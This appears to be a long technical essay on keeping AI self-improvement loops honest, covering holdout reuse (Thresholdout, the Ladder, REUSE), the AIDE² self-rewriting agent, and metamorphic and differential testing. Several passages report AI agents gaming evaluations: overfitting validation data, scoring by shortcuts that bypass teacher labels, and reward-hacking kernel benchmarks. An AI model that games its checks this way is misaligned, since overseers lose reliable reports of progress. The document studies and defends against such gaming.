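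Reusing held-out data can inflate a score even when nobody intends an attack. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables, all of them pure noise. As a precaution, the analyst dropped any variable whose relationship to the labels in the training data did not also show up in the held-out data, then picked the 500 remaining variables most strongly related to the labels in the training data. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the same held-out data, although its true accuracy was 50%.

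### Answering questions without giving the test away

Adaptive data analysis studies how many questions one can answer accurately from a dataset when each question may depend on earlier answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, showed that when each answer is an ordinary average, the data required can grow in proportion to the number of questions, which is no better than collecting new data for each question. With a suitable amount of random noise added to each answer, the data required grows only with roughly the square root of the number of questions.

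Adding noise to answers makes them less exact but more reliable. Differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's personal data, explains why. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one record barely alters the probability of any output. An analyst who sees only its outputs can learn what is true of the data in general but very little about individual records. Overfitting depends on details of individual records, so the noise that protects privacy also limits overfitting.

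Their later paper turns this into a practical procedure called Thresholdout:

1. The analyst submits a question, such as the accuracy of a new model. The procedure computes the answer on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the procedure adds some noise, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
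3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget *B*.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the analyst asks *m* questions and wants every answer to be within *τ* of the truth, with probability at least *1 − β*. The number of held-out items required is then of the order of

*(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}*.

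The first factor is what the analyst would need even if all the questions were fixed in advance. The second accounts for adaptivity and depends on how often the analyst overfits, not on the number of questions. The guarantee assumes that the held-out items are independent draws from the population of interest and that the analyst has no other access to them. In the simulation where the data were pure noise, Thresholdout correctly reported an accuracy close to 50%, although Dwork and colleagues used less noise in the algorithm than their proof requires.

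### The Ladder

A loop that keeps its best version needs less than this. It does not have to know the score of every failed attempt. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine learning competitions, where contestants submit predictions again and again and watch their place on a public leaderboard. It works with the loss, an error score between 0 and 1:

1. The organiser chooses a step size *η* and sets the best loss so far to infinity.
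2. For each submission, the Ladder computes the loss on the hidden test data.
3. If this is lower than the best so far by more than *η*, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of *η*, publishes it and records it as the new best.
4. Otherwise it publishes the old best again.

A contestant learns nothing from a slightly lucky submission, so the voting attack has very little information to combine. With a well-chosen step size, after *k* submissions on *n* items, the published best loss very likely differs from the true best loss by at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound depends on *k* only through its logarithm, whereas the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow with √(k/n).

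The proof limits the number of different feedback records a contestant could see. The loss lies between 0 and 1, and each published improvement lowers it by about *η* or more, so there can be only about *1/η* improvements, or about 20 with a step of 0.05. A full record of what the contestant saw is therefore a short list of when the improvements came and what the new values were. The number of possible lists is limited, and each one determines the contestant's next submission. Every submission that could arise is therefore fixed before anyone looks at the test data, so the usual statistics for candidates fixed in advance apply to all of them.

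The Ladder also assumes that the test items are independent draws from the population of interest, and it guarantees accuracy only for the best submission. Contestants can weaken it by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that if a contestant has *M* accounts, the organiser needs about *M* times as many test items. Parallel AI agents that share what they learn are much like one contestant with many accounts, so they should share one Ladder.

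Neither procedure protects against shortcuts that work across the whole population the test items were drawn from. For example, if every item comes from the same five language models, a judge that recognises their styles will pass.

### Limited feedback for AI agents

Reusing a test set often does less damage in practice than it could in theory. Blum and Hardt reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions. The contestants had overfitted very little, and the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the ordinary one.

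Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found something similar with AI agents. Agents running on Claude Opus developed models for eight datasets, covering tasks such as image classification and language modelling. In one condition, the agent received only one bit of feedback after each attempt, indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. These agents did at least as well as agents that saw the full score. Limiting feedback to one bit also makes the error easy to bound. For 50 attempts and 5,000 validation items, with 95% confidence overall, measured accuracy is within 2.4 points of true accuracy for the first model and within 4.7 points for the seventh improvement.

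When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the agents overfitted badly. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. To detect this, the researchers summarise the agent's method in a few dozen tokens and give the summary to a fresh agent that has only the training data. A good method still works after this step because an instruction such as "use this optimizer with larger batches" fits in the summary, while a long list of the validation set's quirks does not. The check caught all of the overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9% of those that were not overfitted.

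*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee. Its procedure, REUSE, compares each candidate with the current system on a hidden test set. It counts the items that only the candidate gets right and the items that only the current system gets right, then calculates how often a fair coin would give a split that lopsided. The candidate can win only if that probability is below a threshold. The proposer learns only which candidate won, if any.

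The threshold gets stricter as the search goes on. In round *t*, after *p* promotions and with *K* candidates per round, each comparison gets an error allowance of

*α wₜ vₚ / (C(t − 1, p) Kᵖ⁺¹)*.

Here *α* is the total error the user will accept, and *wₜ* and *vₚ* are weights that divide it among rounds and numbers of promotions. *C(t − 1, p)* is the number of ways to choose which *p* of the *t − 1* earlier rounds ended in a promotion. Together with the powers of *K*, it covers every history the proposer could have seen. With probability at least *1 − α*, every promotion in the run is then a true improvement on the population the test was sampled from.

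This protection makes small gains harder to detect as testing continues. With 10,000 test items, eight candidates per round, versions that differ on 5% of items, and an *α* of 5%, REUSE can reliably detect a gain of about 0.8 points in the first round. By round 100, after five promotions, the gain has to be about 2.2 points.

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with other acceptance rules in runs of 200 rounds, in which a small language model improved a program that predicts types of forest cover. Up to 20.7% of promotions were false under the other rules, while none were false under REUSE. REUSE's final programs were about as good as those from the best of the other rules. Hu and Tang also found that stricter acceptance rules did not improve their loops' final results, and some made them worse by rejecting useful changes. Strict acceptance seems to do more to make the record of progress trustworthy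 than to improve the final system.

All of these guarantees fail if the proposer can reach the test data by another route. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) assembled the final test data only after the search was complete, so the agent had no file to find. The paper warns that an agent with internet access might still download such data itself. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a project to make agents cheaper to run, rejects any candidate that fails its final validation and never feeds the result back into the search.

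### An agent that rewrites its own code

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most thoroughly tested self-improvement loops so far. The system, AIDE², improves the program that surrounds a language model and decides which ideas to try, what to remember and which result to submit. The language model itself stays the same.

The system runs one loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model or solving a scheduling-style puzzle. It sees a public score for each attempt and submits one solution when its budget runs out. The system scores that solution on private data, and the agent's grade is its average private score over all tasks. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite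 if its grade is the highest so far. Every version has the same budget, so none can get a higher grade by using a larger one.

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years got 0.749.

Separating the scores protects against one kind of overfitting, because the research agent cannot tune its solutions to the private data. Across this run and two repeats, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current version on the public score, so the private score evidently made a difference. But the private grade is not held out from the outer loop, because the outer agent sees it after every rewrite and the system uses it to pick the winner. The 0.778 is therefore subject to the winner's curse. If the noise in a grade had a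 standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 99 rewrites that had no real effect would look about 0.025 better than the original, which is a third of the reported gain.

The number of accepted rewrites doesn't show much either. If the agents are all equally good and their grades have independent noise, the nth agent has a 1/n chance of getting the highest grade so far. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 is about 4.2, so a loop with 99 rewrites that improve nothing would accept about four. The two repeat runs accepted two and four. The main run's seven is slightly stronger evidence of improvement because five came after step 20, where chance alone would give about 1.5.

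The best evidence that the gains are not due to chance comes from four outside benchmarks that had no influence on the search. ALE-Bench uses optimization problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses problems in research code. In WeatherBench 2, the agent improves a physics-based weather model. The table gives the scores with their standard errors.

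| Benchmark | Original agent | Final agent | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench (%) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final agent beats the original by about seven standard errors on ALE-Bench and by more than three on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. Luck in the search cannot explain these gains, because nobody used these scores to choose the agent. The final agent also beats the original on weather, but that result comes from three runs of a single task.

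The comparison with the engineers' agent is much less clear. The final agent is far ahead on ALE-Bench, but it leads by about one standard error on MLE-Bench and a fifth of one on FML-Bench. On the weather task it leads by about two standard errors, again from three runs. Srikanth and colleagues write that the agent "matches or exceeds" the engineers' one, which is fair if it isn't read as a win on all four tasks.

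It is also unclear which rewrites helped. One accepted change penalised scores far from the middle of the leading group, to stop the agent from submitting a solution that had scored well by luck. The researchers replayed this rule on the benchmark runs and found that it had never changed which solution the agent submitted. Another change repaired a scoring script that failed an entire task if a single test case crashed. The repair may have raised the grade without making the agent better at research, though it would not explain the gains on the outside benchmarks.

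Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on a kind of task not included in the search. The agents had to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The researchers timed each kernel alone, as the agent had done, and then inside a real training program. They counted it as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster alone but crashed in the training program or kept less than half of its speed-up there. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% for the version at step 47 and 32% for the final one. The rate for the engineers' agent was 39%.

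These rates are uncertain because they come from only 38 pairs of kernels and training programs. The fall from 55% to 32% is about nine pairs, or roughly two standard errors if the pairs are independent and fewer if they are not. It is probably real, but a repeat on more kernels would help confirm it. The difference between 32% and 39% is about three pairs and could easily be chance. The measure can also mislead, since an agent that rarely speeds up a kernel will rarely count as hacking.

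The study does not settle whether the improved agent is also better at improving agents, which is the largest claim one might draw from the title. Srikanth and colleagues put the version from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent in the same role. Each had three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point, and the average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. They call the result inconclusive and say that more runs, with outside benchmarks for each final agent, would cost too much.

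## Metamorphic testing: checking how results should change together

The protections against luck and overuse all start from a score, which usually depends on somebody knowing the correct answers. Metamorphic testing can find some faults without those answers. It checks whether a program obeys a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the program's outputs should be related when its inputs change in a known way.

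*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a program that computes sines. Few people can tell whether −0.5366 is the right value for sin(12), with the angle in radians. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the program should give the same output for 12 as for π − 12, which is about −8.858. If the program mistakenly treats its inputs as degrees, it returns 0.208 for 12 and −0.154 for π − 12. Either could be a sine, but they should be equal, so the program is wrong.

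Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, give a formal definition. Let *f* be the function that a correct program computes, with inputs in *X* and outputs in *Y*. A metamorphic relation is a set *R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ*, with *n* at least 2, such that

*(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) ∈ R*

for all inputs. For the sine, *R* contains every *(x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂)* in which *y₁ = y₂* whenever *x₂ = π − x₁*. The tester picks a source input *x₁*, constructs the follow-up input *x₂* from it, runs the program on both and checks whether the results belong to *R*.

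Satisfying the relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, a program that always returns 0.5 satisfies it. That program fails a second relation, sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, but one that returns −sin(x) satisfies both. To reject the second program, the tester needs a fact from outside the relations, such as sin(π/2) = 1.

### How far a few relations can replace an oracle

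Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). They observed that testers usually learned nothing more from a test once the program had passed it, and proposed using passed tests to construct new ones. In one of their examples, a program meant to find a number's position in a sorted list correctly finds 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. The tester then searches for the neighbours, 18 and 40, which should be one place to either side. The program fails to find them because it skips an entry each time it moves to the upper half of the list.

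Another example is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. It is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest, but the distance from *a* to *b* should equal the distance from *b* to *a*. As Chen and colleagues point out, this fails if some links run in only one direction, like one-way streets. Many relations have such preconditions, and a tester who overlooks them will mistake a correct program for a faulty one.

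Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively Does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, measured how well such relations can replace an oracle. They made 4,733 mutants, copies with one planted fault each, from five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines for tasks such as multiplying matrices. Students with no experience of metamorphic testing had three hours of training, then spent up to ninety minutes alone on each program listing as many relations as they could. The trainers removed 11 invalid relations, leaving 99.

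The researchers tested each mutant in three ways, with about 1,000 inputs each time. Without an oracle, they could detect a fault only if the program crashed. With the correct program as an oracle, they could detect any wrong output. With metamorphic testing, they could detect crashes and broken relations. If these methods detect *n_c*, *n_o* and *n_m* mutants, the share of the gap that metamorphic testing closes is

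*(n_m − n_c) / (n_o − n_c)*.

Using all the relations for a program closed between 96% and 118% of the gap. The figure can exceed 100% because the follow-up inputs sometimes revealed faults that the oracle's inputs missed. On average, three to six randomly chosen relations were enough to close 90% of the gap. Single relations varied widely. Of the 99 relations, 19 closed at least 90% of the gap alone, while 14 closed less than 10%. The relations also exposed three real faults in the published programs before the researchers had planted any.

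These results are encouraging, but the programs were small and had exact specifications, and the planted faults were simple, such as a wrong arithmetic operator. These conditions are rare in AI research. Researchers can still apply the same idea to a model's answers, the code that trains it, the evaluator, and the claim that a particular change caused an improvement.

### Model answers

The simplest relation for a language model is that rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change the answer. Other relations require the answer to change in a specific way. For example, if a model is given a passage in which one company buys another, swapping the two names in the passage should reverse its answer about which company owns the other.

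Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, describes a study that collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier work and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all old models by now, in about 560,000 tests. On average 18% of the tests failed, and for some relations up to 80% did. The researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand and judged about 62% to be real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. A failure on a relation with many false alarms is therefore weak evidence of a fault until someone checks it.

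Some failures are also due to chance, because language models often choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, two independent runs will disagree 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of the time. A tester should first measure this rate of disagreement by repeating the original questions, and count only the disagreement above it as sensitivity to wording.

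A lower failure rate on metamorphic tests is useful evidence that a proposed change is an improvement only alongside some measure of whether the answers are right, because a model can easily be consistent without any ability. For example, a model that labels every film review "positive" never changes its answer when someone rewords a review.

### Training code

Relations for training code can be much more exact. A training program usually processes a batch of examples, computes the average direction in which the parameters should move (the gradient), and then adjusts them. An average does not depend on order, so shuffling the examples within a batch should not change the gradient. If it does, one example may be affecting how the program processes another. The relation does not hold for shuffling examples between batches, because the program adjusts the parameters after each batch and the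 final model will differ.

Even within a batch, the match will not be perfect, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition affects the rounding. *TTrace* (2025) warns that rounding errors in training can be large enough to make a bug's effects hard to distinguish. A tester has to measure the ordinary variation and set a tolerance above it, so faults with smaller effects will pass.

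*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of such checks that Amazon uses in production. One check sets the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the model, to zero and trains for a single step. The exported model should then be identical to the original. Another stops a training run, resumes it and checks that the program has restored its saved state exactly. For one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the program failed to restore a step counter. After the restart, the loss (the model's prediction error) differed by up to 3.7% from its value in an uninterrupted run. Repeating the uninterrupted run changed the loss by at most 0.02%.

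The system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent: training continued with no error message and a falling loss. In one case, the program loaded some of gpt-oss-20b's weight matrices with rows and columns swapped. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it still fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training. Comparing each part of training with a trusted reference was the first check to reveal 29 of the 32 silent problems. Many of these comparisons use an independent calculation as the reference, so the result does not show how well metamorphic relations work alone. An AI agent chooses which checks to run but cannot change the rules for passing them.

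Somebody has to think of these checks, and training software changes quickly. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, built TrainCheck, which infers them from training programs that work well:

1. It records the function calls and changes of state in the good programs.
2. It uses general templates to propose rules, such as that two quantities stay equal, and keeps those that the records support.
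3. It works out the conditions under which each rule holds.
4. It checks the rules continuously while a new program trains.

Most of these rules are invariants, which should hold within every run, whereas a metamorphic relation connects different runs. Both can be checked without knowing what the trained model should look like.

In 2022, a bug went unnoticed for 10 days during the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. The developers had split most layers across processors but kept full copies of some small layers on each one. These should have stayed identical, but the bug limited the size of the adjustments on only the first processor, so the copies slowly drifted apart. The loss and accuracy looked normal. A rule that the copies must match would have exposed the bug at once. The rule needs a precondition that restricts it to the copied layers, because the split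 layers are supposed to differ.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. Existing methods detected only two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries. It is meant to catch faults in the code, not poor choices of settings, so a run can satisfy every rule it checks and still produce a worse model.

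### The evaluator

Shuffling the labels in a test set can check the program that scores predictions against them. Even perfect predictions should match the shuffled labels only by chance. In a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of each answer, the score should fall to about 50%. If the score was 80% before the shuffle and stays there, the program must be giving credit for something other than matching the labels.

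Shuffling the training labels and rerunning the whole method can show whether its score depends on the teacher's labels. Suppose a weak teacher is right 60% of the time and a strong student trained on true labels reaches 80%. A method that relies entirely on the teacher's labels should fall to 50% after the shuffle, for a performance gap recovered of (50 − 60)/(80 − 60), or −0.5. In the weak-to-strong experiment by Wen and colleagues, some agents picked the most common answer to each mathematics problem or ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Neither trick uses the teacher's labels, so shuffling them would hardly have changed the score.

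But a method can score above chance without cheating, because a strong model usually knows something about a task before any training, and the experiment allowed methods to draw on that knowledge. For these methods, the shuffled score only shows how much of the result does not come from the teacher. To tell whether that part is legitimate, a researcher could compare the shuffled score with the strong model's score before training.

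The earlier experiment with random rewards was a test of this kind. Most of Qwen's gain remained, so that part could not have come from information in the rewards. This result gave researchers a good reason to look for another cause, though it did not identify one.

Label-shuffling misses any fault that depends on the labels being right. Suppose some test questions and their correct answers have leaked into the training data. Shuffling the training labels scrambles the leaked answers too, so the score falls to chance and the leak goes unnoticed. A judge that learns which language model writes the best programs also passes the check, because it can learn this only from the true labels.

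### The claim

When a proposer credits a gain to one part of a change, removing that part should remove the gain. Researchers call this an ablation. If *S′* is the changed system, *C* is the credited component and *S* is the original system, the expected relation is

*Q(S′ without C) ≈ Q(S)*,

provided that *C* is supposed to explain the whole gain. One of the agents' methods in the weak-to-strong experiment estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example. A suitable ablation would replace these estimates with a single average error rate for all examples. If the score hardly changed, the separate estimates could not explain the gain, however sensible the explanation sounded.

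Wen and colleagues found that the agents usually ran many ablations themselves and had already removed most of the components that did nothing. Removing them makes the methods simpler, but the agents judged the ablations by the same score they were trying to raise.

Removing one component at a time can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a system scores 70 without components *A* and *B*, and 76 with either one or both. Removing only *A* or only *B* from the full system changes nothing, so each looks useless, but removing both loses 6 points. Testing all four combinations reveals this, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra component. The comparison is also unfair if the remaining settings suit the system only when a component *C* is present, because removing *C* may then hurt the score for reasons unrelated to what *C* does.

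A successful ablation shows what caused the higher score, but the score may not reflect a real improvement. For example, if a system judges programs by recognising who wrote them, removing the part that recognises authors will remove the gain as predicted.

### A worked case: swap consistency

One of the agents' best methods was based on a metamorphic relation. In the chat task, swapping the order of the two replies should not change which one is better, so a model that gives reply A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first should give reply B a 10% chance when B comes first.

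Let *p_orig* be the model's probability that the first reply is better in the original order, and *p_swap* the same probability after the swap. For each pair, the method computes

*fitness = (1 − |p_orig − (1 − p_swap)|) × |2p − 1|*,

where *p* is the model's probability in the original order. The first factor measures consistency. The second measures confidence, and is 0 when the model is undecided and 1 when it is certain. The table works this out for a pair in which reply A, the first in the original order, is better.

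| Model | *p_orig* | *p_swap* | Consistency | Confidence | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always picks the first reply | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always says 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both factors are necessary. Without the first, a model that always picks the first reply would get full marks, and without the second, so would a model that always gives a probability of ½. But replacing every probability *p* with 1 − *p* leaves both factors unchanged, so any model scores the same as its opposite, and a model that is always wrong scores as well as one that is always right. The program that returns −sin(x) poses the same problem.

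The method first trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the strong model's internal activity, to give opposite answers when the replies swap places. This separates the pairs into two groups but does not determine which group is which, so the method labels them in the way that agrees with the weak teacher on most pairs. It then trains the strong model mainly on examples where the probe and the teacher agree. Finally, it makes small random changes to the model's parameters and moves towards those that raise the average fitness on 200 unlabelled training pairs. Wen and colleagues report a performance gap recovered of 0.93.

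Even a poor teacher can settle the direction. If the probe is right on a share *a* of pairs, the teacher is right on a share *t*, and their errors are independent, they agree on a share

*at + (1 − a)(1 − t)*.

With *a* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.6, this is 58%, and 42% for the reversed probe. On 1,000 pairs the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the method would almost certainly choose correctly.

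A model that confidently prefers the longer reply also gets a fitness of 1, because it still picks the same reply when the two change places. If the teacher somewhat prefers longer replies too, it will probably agree with this rule instead of exposing it. Because the method trains the model to raise its fitness, high fitness after training is no longer independent evidence that the model is right.

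### When the relation itself is wrong

A failed test counts against a system only if the relation is valid, and relations about language often are not. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, had a language model rewrite texts in ways that were supposed to leave a classifier's labels unchanged. In one of their illustrations, a film review changes from "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". A classifier that switches its label from positive to negative here fails the test, although the switch is arguably correct.

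The method used two automatic filters to remove bad rewrites. One estimates whether each version implies the other and uses the lower of the two scores, so that a rewrite cannot pass just by dropping part of the meaning. The other rejects rewrites that sound much less natural than the original. By targeting the words that most affected the classifier's decision, the method found 2.30 times as many verified failures as simpler rewriting rules did. A failure counted as verified if the rewrite passed the filters. Human annotators mostly agreed that the accepted rewrites kept the correct label. But the filters are models too, so part of the oracle problem is now checking their judgments.

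Language models can also suggest new relations, and Zheng and colleagues review work that derives them from documentation and source code. This saves a lot of effort, but a plausible suggestion may still be false. Someone has to establish that a correct system would always satisfy the relation, or at least measure how often a good system breaks it.

A relation that was valid for the old system may be wrong for a better one. One of the agents' weak-to-strong methods trains first on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them. A tester who required the same result after reordering the examples would reject this method, even though it is designed to depend on their order. Rules inferred from existing programs carry the same risk, because they may describe how people have usually trained models rather than what training requires.

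Relations sometimes need revising, but a proposer that can declare a relation obsolete can dismiss any inconvenient failure. To prevent this, Wen, Wang and colleagues keep the rules fixed within each version of Plumbline. A human reviewer decides which new checks enter the next version, which then re-evaluates the stored records.

### Relations that can be proved

In some fields, a relation is mathematically guaranteed to be valid. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) study language models that turn a written problem into equations for a solver. A problem might ask how many vans and trucks a company should use to deliver its goods at the lowest cost. The solver often runs without error even though the equations describe the wrong problem.

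The problem's text states what each number means, which determines how the best solution should respond when that number changes. For example, a larger budget cannot make the best available plan worse. If all requirements are zero and every activity costs money, the lowest cost is zero. If two activities play identical roles in the problem, swapping all their numbers leaves the best value unchanged. Li and Hai prove a set of such relations and check each one's preconditions before applying it.

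They tested 326 correct models and 6,947 copies with one planted error each. The tests flagged none of the correct models. An earlier method, which changes a limit drastically and flags the model if the optimal value moves by less than 5%, flagged 54.9% of the correct models. The new tests caught 56.1% of the errors in five central categories, such as reversing a constraint or leaving one out. The tests also caught 40.4% of the faulty models that gave the correct optimal value for the original numbers, which a comparison with the known answer would have accepted.

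These figures assume a reliable description of the problem's structure. With only the information available in ordinary use, the tests detected 29.2% of all planted errors, down from 44.5%, and caught no omitted constraints. In a trial where a language model also extracted the meaning of each number from the text, the tests flagged 155 of 562 generated models whose optimal value was correct. About three quarters of these flags came from extraction mistakes. The proof guarantees that a flagged model contradicts the stated meanings, which can themselves be wrong.

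Li and Hai also prove that some errors are invisible to tests of this kind:

- Multiplying the whole objective by a positive constant changes no comparison between plans. This is harmless, because the best plan stays the same.
- An extra constraint that makes no difference at any tested point cannot be detected, though it may matter elsewhere.
- If the model consistently multiplies one number by the wrong factor, as in a mistake about units, every test that varies only that number can still pass. Raising the number still moves the result in the right direction. Exchanging two equivalent activities can reveal the mistake, because only one of them has the wrong factor.

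The experimental results matched these predictions. The tests caught none of the planted errors of the first two kinds and 38.8% of the third kind, almost all through exchanges.

Another proof shows that no threshold can make a method both useful and free of false alarms if the method raises an alarm whenever the result reacts too little to a change. If a company has far more trucks than it needs, losing some of them should have no effect, so a correct model will look as unresponsive as one that has left out the limit on trucks. Checking beforehand whether the limit should matter can distinguish these cases.

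### What a pass and a failure establish

A failure proves that at least one of the outputs is wrong if the relation is valid, its preconditions hold and the difference is too large to be noise, but it does not show which output is wrong or where the fault lies. If the relation's validity is uncertain, a failure is only a reason to investigate, because it could come from a fault in the system, a bad rewrite or a mistake in comparing the outputs.

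A pass proves only that the outputs satisfied the relation on the inputs tested. It should raise confidence more if a larger share of faulty systems would have failed. Suppose a share *d* of faulty systems fail and correct systems never do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is faulty by *1 − d*. If half of all generated optimization models were faulty and the tests caught 29.2% of them, a model that passed would still have a 41% chance of being faulty. Adding relations helps only if they catch faults the earlier ones miss. Ten kinds of paraphrase may add little, since a model that is consistently wrong can pass them all.

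Neither result shows whether a change improved the system, so the old version needs the same tests. If both versions pass, the relation gives no reason to prefer the new one. If both fail in the same way, the fault was there before the change, and rejecting the change would not remove it.

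## Differential testing: comparing versions, implementations and judges

In differential testing, the tester takes two systems that do the same job, runs them on the same inputs, and investigates the cases where they disagree. Unlike metamorphic testing, this does not require a rule about how correct outputs change together. If the task has one correct answer, at least one system must be wrong wherever they disagree, though the disagreement does not show which.

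*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes testing C compilers this way at the computer maker DIGITAL. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions. It is hard to say what a random 500-line program should print, but it should print the same thing with every correct compiler. McKeeman's team generated random programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. One compiler treated the condition "if (1.1)" as false, although C counts every nonzero number as true. The team found new bugs every day, mostly in the compilers it used for comparison.

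Two correct compilers can produce different results from the same program because the C standard leaves some results up to the compiler. Whenever that might have happened, the system rebuilt the test program with extra checks and discarded it if it broke the standard's rules. It then shortened each remaining program by making changes, such as deleting a statement, and checking whether the compilers' results still differed. This could take 10,000 compilations, but it typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few that a person could understand.

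A disagreement means different things depending on the second system. A reference implementation is a version that people already trust, and it can be slow and simple because it only has to be correct. For example, a developer might check a fast version of a neural network's attention mechanism against a short program that follows the textbook formula. If their outputs differ, this suggests a bug in the fast version, unless the reference has a bug.

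Comparing with the previous version usually takes less work, because that version already exists. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes this practice at Google, where ordinary test cases do not scale to billions of lines of code. But the previous version may itself be wrong, so a difference shows only that the change affected behavior. Agreement is no evidence against older faults, because both versions share them.

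People or agents write an independent reimplementation from a description of the task, without having seen the existing code. It can expose faults that every version of the original has inherited. Bertran and colleagues use this kind of comparison to check for overfitting, by having a fresh agent rebuild a method from a short summary. When implementations disagree, the cause may also be an ambiguous description. With three or more implementations, a majority vote can settle the disagreement, and McKeeman suggested that the makers of an outvoted compiler should either fix it or prove the majority wrong. Patel and Hierons note that correct programs can lose such votes.

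### Sorting the differences

An optimization should make a program run faster or use fewer resources without changing its outputs. If a proposer rewrites matrix multiplication code and the product changes by more than rounding error, something is wrong. Any such difference is suspect, so the comparison needs little interpretation.

A better model has to give different answers from the old one on some inputs, because a version that agreed with it on every input could not be more accurate. Suppose a company retrains a customer service model to calculate refunds correctly. The old model offered $40 to a customer entitled to $45, and the new one offers $45, as intended. The new model might also mention the delivery date before the amount instead of after it, which is harmless, or start turning down valid claims written in Spanish, which is harmful.

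A tester could sort the differences like this:

1. Before running anything, write down which outputs the change should affect and how. Here the amounts should change, but not the decisions about who qualifies.
2. Run the old version twice on the same inputs to find out how often it disagrees with itself by chance.
3. Run both versions on the same inputs, including many that the change should not affect. Compare the amount and the decision, not the wording.
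4. Group the remaining differences by what changed and where, and shorten an example from each group until only the relevant part is left.
5. Settle as many groups as possible automatically, with a calculation, a written rule or a metamorphic relation.
6. Give a random sample of the rest to a person or a judge model, without revealing which version produced which answer. Record the cases that remain unclear as unclear.

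The written prediction is especially important when the proposer is an AI agent, which could otherwise explain almost any difference afterwards as intended.

Comparing two versions also puts an upper bound on the gain, even when the correct answers are unknown. If the versions give different answers on a share *q* of the inputs, accuracy cannot have changed by more than *q*. If a proposer reports a 6-point gain from a change that altered 4% of the answers, it has made a mistake.

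As in any paired comparison, experts need to judge only the inputs on which the two versions differ. Suppose the versions differ on 500 of 10,000 inputs, and experts examine a random 100 of those. They find the new version right in 60 cases, the old one right in 30 and neither right in 10. The estimated gain is 5% × (60 − 30)/100, or 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.45. If the experts had instead drawn their 100 inputs from all 10,000, only about five would have shown any difference. They should still look separately at the 30 cases where only the old version was right, in case most of them affect one group of users.

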